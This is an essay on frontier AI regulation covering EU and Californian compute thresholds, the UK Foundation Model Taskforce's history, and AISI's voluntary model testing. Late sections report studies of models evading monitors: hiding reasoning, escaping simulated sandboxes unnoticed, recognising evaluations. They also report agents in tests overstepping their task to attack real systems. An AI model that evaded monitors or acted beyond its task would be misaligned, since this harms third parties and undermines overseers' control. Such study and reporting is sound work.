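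The JRC (2025), the Commission's in-house research centre, organised a pool of experts to study the question between September 2024 and June 2025. The Commission still concluded that compute was "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one for now. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objected that thresholds based on a single quantity depart from the AI Act's original technological neutrality.

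### How many models cross the lines

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025. A separate Epoch AI list, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

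The number of models above the training compute thresholds will probably rise quickly. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, although its other scenarios ranged from 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

These forecasts are hard to check from outside. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even though the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers may have stopped building much larger models, or they may no longer publish enough detail for anyone to tell.

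### What changed in 2026

The EU's higher threshold had not changed by late July 2026, despite a year of discussion. Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported in July 2025 that the Commission was planning an update, and that France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to ease the burden on local firms. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

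In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, and that tens of models were about to cross it. The version of Article 51 dated 27 July 2026 keeps it at 10²⁵. The article also requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, so the delay is hard to defend if the figure is as outdated as its critics believe.

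New York's RAISE Act originally covered large developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's yearly reviews of its own definition also begin that year, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

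### Other ways to choose models

The most direct alternative is to test what a model can do, and in the EU capability is already the formal criterion for systemic risk. But a model cannot be tested before it exists, and the results depend on which tests people run and how hard they try. The Commission also considers it unfeasible to list every capability that would make a model general-purpose. Capability tests are therefore more useful for correcting an initial selection of models than for making one.

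The more users a model has, the further a fault in it could spread. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the AI Act's criteria for designating models, which include reach as well as parameters, data and compute. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But a developer learns how many users a model has only after release, and nobody can reliably count the users of an open-weight model. A model used only inside the company that developed it may also be dangerous despite having very few users.

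A revenue test, like the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, spares small firms, but it reveals little about the model. A well-funded laboratory with no product could train the most capable model in the world and avoid most of California's duties. SB 1047 instead combined a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a training cost above $100 million at market prices, according to the California State Assembly. As computing gets cheaper, the amount needed to meet a cost test rises without new legislation, but the test relies on the developer's own estimate of the cost.

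A legislator could also set the threshold relative to the largest training run, which is one way to make it move as Hooker wanted. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, 235 notable models would be above 10²⁶ by 2030, but only about 11 released that year would have used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. A relative threshold would therefore keep a regulator's workload small. But a developer might not know how much compute its rivals have used, and a model could fall below the threshold when another company trains a bigger one, even if it can still help someone make a weapon.

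Finally, an authority can designate models one at a time. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) appeared. Designation could catch a distilled model that is far more capable than its training compute suggests. But designation is less predictable for companies. They may learn about the extra duties only after release, and under the European Commission's *Article 52* they must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

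## What the UK Foundation Model Taskforce was set up to do

The EU and California wrote a law and then had to decide which models it covers. Britain went about it differently. In 2023 the government chose not to legislate for foundation models and instead paid for a small team inside a ministry to learn about them. That team had three names between March and November: the Foundation Model Taskforce, the Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute. Its main purpose changed too, some months before the first new name. (The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce of 2026 is a separate body that belongs to a later government.)

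### The mandate of March and April 2023

The Taskforce first appeared in the Integrated Review Refresh, a March 2023 paper on foreign and security policy. ChatGPT and Google's Bard had shown what foundation models could do, and the UK government wanted Britain to be "at the forefront of this technology". It promised a group of government and industry experts who would report to the Prime Minister and the head of the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). They would advise ministers directly and "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models", meaning the country's ability to build or run the models itself, or at least be sure of getting them. The passage did not mention the dangers of the models.

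The idea for the Taskforce came partly from the AI Council, whose members had sent ministers a memo in December 2022 asking for quick action. The Council's April 2023 briefing warned of a technology gap that would become harder to close, and listed seven things a national capability should do. The first was to test what the models can and cannot do. The others included helping British firms grow, encouraging public services to adopt AI, and securing the models that national security depends on. The Council did not insist on a British-built model, since the government could also work with allies or buy access.

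The UK government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, followed on 29 March 2023. It set out five principles, including fairness and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them to the uses of AI in their own sectors. The government planned no new regulator and, at first, no new law. Ministers admitted that large language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit and that their flaws could spread, but thought it "premature" to regulate such models specifically because doing so might stifle innovation.

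The white paper went further by raising the idea that developers might have a legal duty to report models above a training-compute threshold. It was published seven months before President Biden's executive order, but ministers only asked for views on whether measuring compute would be useful. In the meantime, a central risk function within government would watch for dangers from foundation models. The Taskforce was to build British capability and make sure the country benefited.

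On 24 April the Taskforce got its initial £100 million. The UK government said it would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first public-service pilots due within six months. The Taskforce would also help direct about £900 million that ministers had separately promised for computing. The plan now included safety, mostly because ministers wanted businesses and the public to trust the models enough to use them. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop, but the announcement included no plan for testing companies' models.

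### What "delegated authority" meant

The government copied the design from the Vaccine Taskforce, a small unit that had bought vaccines for Britain during the pandemic under an outside chair. On 18 June it appointed Ian Hogarth as chair of the AI taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers promised him the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, so that he and his team could make decisions quickly.

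Hogarth's delegated authority seems to have let him choose researchers and projects quickly without freeing him from the normal rules on public money. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself "a start-up inside government" but said that it followed the same rules as the rest of government. It was in effect part of DSIT. The department's top official answered for the taskforce's spending, ministers answered to Parliament, and the Treasury applied its usual controls.

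The Taskforce's direct access to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, probably mattered more. Hogarth reported jointly to him and to the technology secretary, and the Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from the Prime Minister's private office. Sunak himself announced that companies had promised to let the Taskforce examine their models.

The Taskforce had no authority over developers. Parliament had passed no law allowing it to license models, inspect companies, impose fines or demand copies of models. If a developer refused to cooperate, the only remedy was political pressure.

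The comparison with vaccines does not hold here. A vaccine maker wants the government as a customer, so a taskforce with money to spend has some influence over it. A developer that submits a model to government safety tests gains much less, and could face an awkward result just before a release. The April plan included a budget for procurement, so in this respect it was closer to the Vaccine Taskforce than what followed.

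### Safety moves to the front

The change came on 12 June, seven weeks after the April announcement. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said that with £100 million for the Taskforce, Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". This was the same £100 million announced in April. He noted that AI pioneers were warning about extreme risks, and said that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety later that year.

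Six days later, ministers gave Hogarth his priorities. A key focus for the coming months would be safety research before the summit, and the Taskforce would also inform international work on shared safety standards. The announcement no longer included the pilots, and it now presented economic growth and better public services as benefits the country would enjoy once the technology was safe.

### The promise of "early or priority access"

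In the same speech, Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The commitment was voluntary and vague. "Early" suggests access before release, but "priority" might only mean going ahead of other customers afterwards, so a company could arguably keep the promise without ever showing the government an unreleased model.

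The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out a week later that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share, and warned that, without an established legal framework, they could influence the government's approach to the safety of their own products. When critics said that big technology firms might dictate AI policy, a government spokesperson told PoliticsHome that the white paper's approach was "proportionate and adaptable", that ministers would intervene further where they saw a need, and that they had put £100 million into the Taskforce. This answers the complaint that the government was doing nothing, but not the one about influence, because the Taskforce needed the companies' goodwill to do its job.

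By September the Taskforce was writing more ambitiously of "deep model access", which would let its researchers work on evaluations without constraint. But in its second progress report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said only that it had been working with the companies since June to "secure" the access. The arrangements were apparently still unfinished more than four months after the promise.

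They had advanced at least somewhat by 8 November, when Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, spoke to MPs. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records him describing agreements that included "logging-free access", under which companies would not use the government's test questions in any future model. A list of questions about biological weapons, for example, would itself be sensitive.

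Clifford also explained how much access a tester needs. The government should at least be able to test a model in every form in which the public will get it:

- If people will use the model only through a chatbot, testing through a chatbot may be enough.
- If customers will be able to fine-tune it, testers must fine-tune it too, because extra training can bring out dangerous abilities.
- If the developer will release the weights, testers need the full model.

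He said there was broad agreement on this principle. But companies could choose whether to accept it, and a tester who received less than it called for had no legal means of getting more.

### The researchers and their work

On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), the new name acknowledged its role in evaluation. Hogarth reasoned that AI could make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier, and that a neutral party had to test for this, or companies would be "marking their own homework".

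That required people the government did not have. When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT employed one researcher in frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join and had three years of experience. The Taskforce counted 50 years of combined experience on its research team by early September and 150 by 30 October. This is an odd measure of progress, since it reflects whom the government had hired and not what they had found. But the hiring was quick. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had worked on the regulation of frontier AI.

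The advisory board combined AI researchers with people from the security services. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The Taskforce reasoned that intelligence officials know things about weapons and cyberattacks that AI companies don't.

The Taskforce also brought in outside experts, and had 11 partner organisations by the end of October. ARC Evals, a non-profit, was to help assess risks just beyond those of existing models. It had previously tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help. The security firm Trail of Bits worked on cyber risks, and Apollo Research on models that might deceive their developers and escape human control. The Collective Intelligence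 Project lent its two founders to develop tests for social harms. Some of these groups knew the leading companies well, which helped the Taskforce get started and was probably unavoidable with so few specialists in the field.

The research had four themes: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control, and unpredictable progress. The Taskforce planned a ten-minute demonstration on each for the first day of the summit. It worked at first with the data science team in the Prime Minister's office to get computing power. It also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised chips that would allow the Taskforce to run larger experiments. This was one of the few things the April and June plans had in common.

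### What the critics said

Five days after the renaming, Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was investigating large language models, that the money was going mainly on recruiting AI researchers (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said he had 10 "with real frontier expertise". Baroness Harding replied that £100 million buys quite a lot of researchers. Hogarth said they were among the hardest people in the world to hire, because private companies were offering them ten times as much to stay.

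Harding also noticed that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and worried that Hogarth was hiring from a single discipline. Hogarth asked for patience, since the Taskforce was 11 weeks old, and pointed out that one board member, Helen Stokes-Lampard, was a practising family doctor. He defended starting with national security by recalling the WannaCry cyberattack, which had cost the health service about £90 million and disrupted more than 80 of its trusts. The Taskforce broadened a little in October, when it recruited Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI.

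The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked about conflicts of interest because Hogarth had invested in AI start-ups. He said that he and DSIT's top official had reviewed every investment he had made, and that he was selling holdings within the Taskforce's scope, at some cost to himself, for an unpaid job. Stowell accepted that such conflicts were inevitable but wanted the department to publish the steps it had taken.

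Two other witnesses at the hearing had broader objections. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that releases open models, said that France had just put €40 million into open-source development and €500 million into wider work on language models. He welcomed the Taskforce but wanted funding for the whole industry, including the small models that most businesses would use. His company would have benefited from that money, but his request was fairly close to what ministers had promised in April.

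Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had led the AI Council's briefing, supported the Taskforce in general but worried about its structure. He said a central group of specialists absorbs new expertise quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of an organisation. He also wondered why work on national security was not in the Ministry of Defence. His concern about spreading expertise was reasonable, because a team built to test models for cyber and biological risks was not well placed to help a hospital or a call centre use them.

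### The Bletchley Park summit

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. A week earlier, the UK government had published a paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI that drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. The signatories agreed that AI "poses significant risks", a phrase quoted by the AI Safety Institute. Clifford told MPs that it was the first shared international statement of what frontier AI is, what its risks are and how countries might work together on them. It covered catastrophic risks, such as AI helping a terrorist build a biological weapon, and wider harms to society. He also said that the negotiators had to keep it fairly high-level.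 It created no legal duties and seems to have required no immediate changes from developers.

The countries also agreed to commission a report on the state of the science, led by Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. They planned two more summits, the first in South Korea.

The more important result for the Taskforce was a separate agreement on testing. Nine prominent developers agreed to work with the governments of the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford gave two reasons why the state had to be involved. First, companies do not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. Second, competition had increased since 2022, when OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 while it had no serious rival. With several companies now racing,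 every month of testing would keep a product off the market.

The second reason also counts against relying on promises. If commercial pressure makes a company cut its own tests short, the same pressure will tempt it to give a government tester little time. The agreement went further than the June commitments because it covered more companies and clearly meant testing before release, but a developer could still withdraw.

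China signed the Declaration and supported the scientific report but took no part in the testing agreement. Clifford denied there had been a dispute. He said the organisers had always meant to hold that session with allied countries only, because the testing was intrusive and Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets. He added that China's rules were already much stricter than anything in the West, partly for political reasons.

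### The institute, and what happened to the April plan

Sunak announced on 26 October that an AI Safety Institute would continue the Taskforce's work, and the government launched the institute on the last day of the summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the launch as putting the Taskforce "on a permanent footing". Hogarth stayed on as chair, according to Government Business' *UK launches AI Safety Institute*.

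But the institute took over only part of the Taskforce's work. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the institute would continue the safety research and evaluations, while finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capabilities would stay in DSIT as policy functions. Those two functions had been most of the Taskforce's original purpose.

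The promised pilots seem to have disappeared earlier. They were due by 24 October, but neither of the Taskforce's two progress reports mentions one, even though the second came out six days after the deadline. When peers asked about public services in late November, the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, said departments might develop their own approaches in education and health. Some departments may have run their own pilots, but the Taskforce does not appear to have delivered the ones ministers announced in April.

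Camrose could not point to a sovereign model either. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in that session that the government saw advantages in having one but would wait for evidence before deciding whether to build or buy it (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Meanwhile, the government was adding half a billion pounds to the money already committed for computing. It was thus pursuing its capability aim mainly by spending on supercomputers.

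Camrose accepted that the government's emphasis had moved towards safety since the white paper, which he said had perhaps stressed innovation at safety's expense in tone, if not in substance. He denied that the two aims conflict, arguing that people will not adopt AI unless it is safe and they trust it. Hogarth had given peers a different defence in September, calling it "a sequencing challenge" that meant dealing with the security risks first and then turning to the opportunities.

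Both answers are partly right. Testing models and using them well require many of the same things, especially skilled staff and computing power, and a government that understands what a model can do should be better at buying one. The Taskforce's budget could not have paid for a national frontier model. Clifford told MPs that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times as much investment, which would be $600 million to $6 billion. With £100 million, Britain might have built something comparable to GPT-4 just as its successors arrived, whereas the same money could fund a good testing team for some time.

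The aims conflict more when one small team has to pursue both. The researchers had little time before the summit, and any work on public services left less time for testing. A body that invests alongside AI companies and encourages hospitals to buy their products also has a reason to hope that its tests find nothing wrong, which calls its independence into question. Separating the two jobs in November was therefore sensible, although the institute kept the money and the public attention. Camrose put the institute's budget at about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, some £400 million in total, as long as it continued to show its value.

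In February 2024 the Lords committee concluded that the government's focus on safety had become too narrow and could leave Britain behind, according to Tech Monitor. Tech Monitor also found that the criticism surprised industry observers because they considered the government's approach to AI law fairly hands-off. The peers called fears about human extinction exaggerated and wanted ministers to look again at a sovereign British model, Research Live (2024) reported. They also asked for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, which neither the Taskforce nor the institute had the power to impose.

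## Government testing by consent and the British debate over a law

The Taskforce's successor was the AI Safety Institute, which the British government renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Developers still let it test their models voluntarily, under the arrangement Sunak announced in 2023. Labour promised binding rules in 2024 but had not passed any by early December 2026.

### How AISI gets models and what it can do with the results

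AISI receives many of the leading models before the public does. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs in July 2026 that AISI had pre-release access to recent core models from developers including Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. AISI has also tested an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards switched off. Testers need versions without safeguards because a model's refusal does not show whether it could have done the task.

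In May 2024 the Commons science committee was concerned by suggestions that the institute had been unable to access some companies' models. The committee wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' powers had gaps, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

AISI's testers check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. They also try to break its safeguards and study whether it might escape human control. Some tests are lists of questions. In others, the testers give the model a goal and tools in an isolated computer environment and record what it does.

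AISI advises ministers on what it finds and can suggest that the developer make changes. The public sees only what AISI decides to publish. Its latest results, for example, include a model it calls DERWENT, but AISI has not said which company made the model.

If AISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release and the developer disagrees, AISI can try to persuade the company, warn ministers or publish its concerns, but it cannot order a delay. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that people who see AISI as a substitute for regulation have misunderstood its job, since it has no power to make companies engage with it or to respond to a serious risk. Ministers have little more power. In October Narayan told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, but this was only a request.

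By 2025 AISI had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its funding has probably grown since. The latest Budget added £500 million for a package covering frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), but the announcement did not give AISI's share.

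### Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor

Companies increasingly use AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A common precaution is to have a second model, the monitor, check the agent's actions and written reasoning and stop it before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which AISI published on 2 December 2026, tracked the properties that make this possible across AISI's tests of unreleased models. It found that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected when it warned of the problem in May.

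One experiment measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. The researchers rated each problem by how long it would take a strong competition student. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The best earlier model had managed about 6 minutes, so the increase is nearly sevenfold. This matters because a monitor can read a plan only if the agent writes it down, although mathematics is an imperfect stand-in for the planning that a harmful task would need.

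The researchers also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, although they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the test shows that they can hide content but does not measure how often they do so in ordinary use.

In a third experiment, the researchers told agents to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with 32% for DERWENT and less than 15% for earlier models.

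The 45% leaves out the runs in which the model refused to try, and Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the runs there. That lower figure is a better guide to how the tested version behaves when asked to escape, though the 45% better indicates what it could do if it stopped refusing. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

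Another difficulty is that models can recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the unreleased version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and this problem would remain even if the law gave AISI access to every model it asked for.

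### The test that went wrong

In July 2026, AI agents in an AISI cyber test went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The testers had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests.

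It then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence body, helped. By 1 October AISI was able to resume most of its testing, although some of the security work was unfinished.

OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents from that summer in which models under test got into other organisations' systems. AISI's accident was therefore not unusual, and by publishing it AISI did what many people want developers to do. But the accident complicates the case for giving AISI more power, because a company that hands over an unreleased model with its safeguards off has to trust the government to contain it.

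### The law that did not come

Labour won the general election of July 2024 with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The campaign group ControlAI reports that Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said Labour would make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, and that the government later promised to make AISI a statutory body. The second promise would not necessarily fulfil the first, because a statute could give AISI a permanent legal existence and protect it from a minister who wanted to close it without giving it the power to demand models from companies.

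Timing was also in dispute. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepted that Britain might eventually need a regulator for frontier AI, but noted that safety standards and the science of the risks were still immature. The government could create the regulator soon, or leave it to a later bill and perhaps give ministers interim powers. The institute asked for a clear timetable if ministers chose to wait.

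Keir Starmer's government did not introduce a bill on frontier models, and the work lapsed. Ministers had become more interested in AI's potential to boost economic growth. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the government's approach similarly but credited it with reducing some risks, especially to national security.

By June 2026 a speaker in the House of Lords was asking ministers to put their AI principles, presumably the five in the 2023 white paper, into statute (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 8 July Narayan told MPs that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach, but that AISI was already getting access (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

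Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Prime Minister that month and abolished the science department, which had housed AISI. AISI moved to the centre of government, and Narayan now attends Cabinet and works from the Cabinet Office. These changes restored the short route to the Prime Minister that the Taskforce had under Sunak, but gave AISI no new powers over companies.

The short route has been useful. On 29 November AISI's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they were highly uncertain about this. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for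 global action* (2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and had it published.

Parliament had been pressing ministers since the summer. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She also asked about Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit. Clifford had taken a global lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. The case also illustrates how few people have this expertise and how easily they move between government and the companies it tests.

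Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a dedicated AI law. It objected that powerful developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, though these businesses often have less money and are less able to spot the risks. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator able to enforce the rules, according to its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

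### The ten gaps

The most detailed criticism came from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne. On 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on the same day, and then questioned AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

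The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. The committee presented regulation as a condition of economic growth. It cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but argued that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and that recent incidents had damaged this trust. It found ten gaps in British law and made recommendations on each:

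1. Definitions: Britain has not settled which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. Model access: no statute lets the government demand a model for testing.
3. Verification: nobody independent has to check a developer's safety claims.
4. Internal use: there are too few controls on training, on containment, and on how a company uses a model before release.
5. Evidence: developers do not have to show that a model is safe before releasing it.
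6. Incident reports: developers do not have to report serious failures.
7. Power to stop: the government cannot restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Irreversible release: safeguards are too weak for models that nobody can recall, such as open-weight ones.
9. Liability: people who suffer harm have inadequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers: employees who report dangers have too little protection.

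The committee suggested that Britain may need five approaches at once: targeted rules for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. It thought that each would have limitations alone, which seems right. Criminal penalties, for instance, do not address a model that escapes its developer's control, and a duty to prevent harm is difficult to enforce until somebody has defined the harm.

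Access, incident reports and the power to stop a release would change AISI's position most. A duty to report incidents is the easiest of the three. California already requires reports from the largest frontier developers, so a similar British duty would probably add little to their work. The government would also no longer have to wait for a company to volunteer the information.

Access is harder because the law would have to say what a developer must hand over. Under a badly drafted statute, a developer could comply by providing only a chat window, which would not let AISI test the model without its safeguards. The fourth gap also raises the question of whether the government could ask for a model that a company uses internally and does not intend to sell.

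A power to stop a release is the hardest to design. The committee acknowledges that companies in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach, develop most of the leading models. Ministers could forbid a company to offer its model to British customers but could not stop it from releasing the model elsewhere, and if the weights were public, anyone in Britain could download them. The power would be more effective if other countries followed AISI's advice, or if losing British customers cost the company a lot. Ministers would also have to decide on uncertain evidence, and a mistaken ban would keep a useful model from hospitals and cyber defenders. The committee wants a government that answers to Parliament to make these decisions, which would at least make it clear who is responsible.

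### The government's case

Narayan has not ruled out a law. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he said ministers would legislate "wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. He thus expects supporters of a new law to show why it is needed, and so far he has preferred to strengthen Britain's defences.

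The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes the measures he announced on 12 October, which follow from this. The government will make more use of frontier models to find weaknesses in its own computer systems, after two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000. AISI and the NCSC are working out how to respond if AI agents cause a major incident, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers also promised to support AI verification (checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems), with details to follow.

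The legal part of the plan depends on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and those that neglect their security will face larger fines. According to the October announcement, the government would explore strengthening the bill and the rules around it to cover AI systems that evade human oversight, and look at how to identify and report near misses.

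There is a good argument for starting here. Ministers can act sooner with the existing bill than with a new one. Britain can also enforce its laws against a British water company, which it usually can't do against a hostile hacker. The need is urgent too. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined.

But the bill mainly regulates the possible victims of an attack. A hospital can report that an agent broke into its systems, but not that the same model escaped from a test in California the month before. The plan covers only one of the three powers that would matter most to AISI, incident reports, and how far it would apply to developers is undecided. It does not include a right to test models or a power to stop a release.

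The government's formal reply to the committee is not due until January 2027, two months after the report. The closest it has come to answering so far is an exchange between Burnham and Byrne on 30 November. Burnham set out four principles as part of his plans for Britain's presidency of the G20. People should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should also serve the public good. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, replied that these principles echoed much of his committee's report. The two do overlap, particularly on incidents and verification. But Burnham offered the principles as the start of an international conversation, and none is yet a duty in British law.

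### Would legal powers secure access or lose it?

The usual argument against legal powers is that AISI depends on goodwill. A willing developer can provide an unreleased model, switch off its safeguards and lend engineers who explain how it works. Parliament could require developers to provide the model, but it is much harder to require them to be helpful. A company that expected a fine might answer through lawyers and supply only what the statute listed. It might also launch its products later in Britain than elsewhere.

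This is a real risk, but goodwill is weakest under the commercial pressure that Clifford described in 2023. A company that has found something alarming in its own model also has an obvious reason to keep testers away. A rule that applied to every developer would at least prevent any of them from losing ground to a rival by waiting for AISI to finish its tests.

The companies may also object less to a British law than they once would have. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. Still, supporting regulation in general is easier than opening an unreleased model to a foreign government. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people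 in the companies had told him intervention was needed.

AISI can download an open-weight model once it is released, so it needs the developer's consent only to test the model beforehand. But safeguards have to be in place before release, so the case for compulsory access is strongest for these models. Many of them, however, come from Chinese developers, whom Britain would find hardest to compel.

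Proposals differ on who should hold the powers. ControlAI wants AISI to become the regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute prefers a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The business committee stresses that AISI is not a regulator, and wants to add legal powers while protecting the voluntary cooperation AISI has built up.

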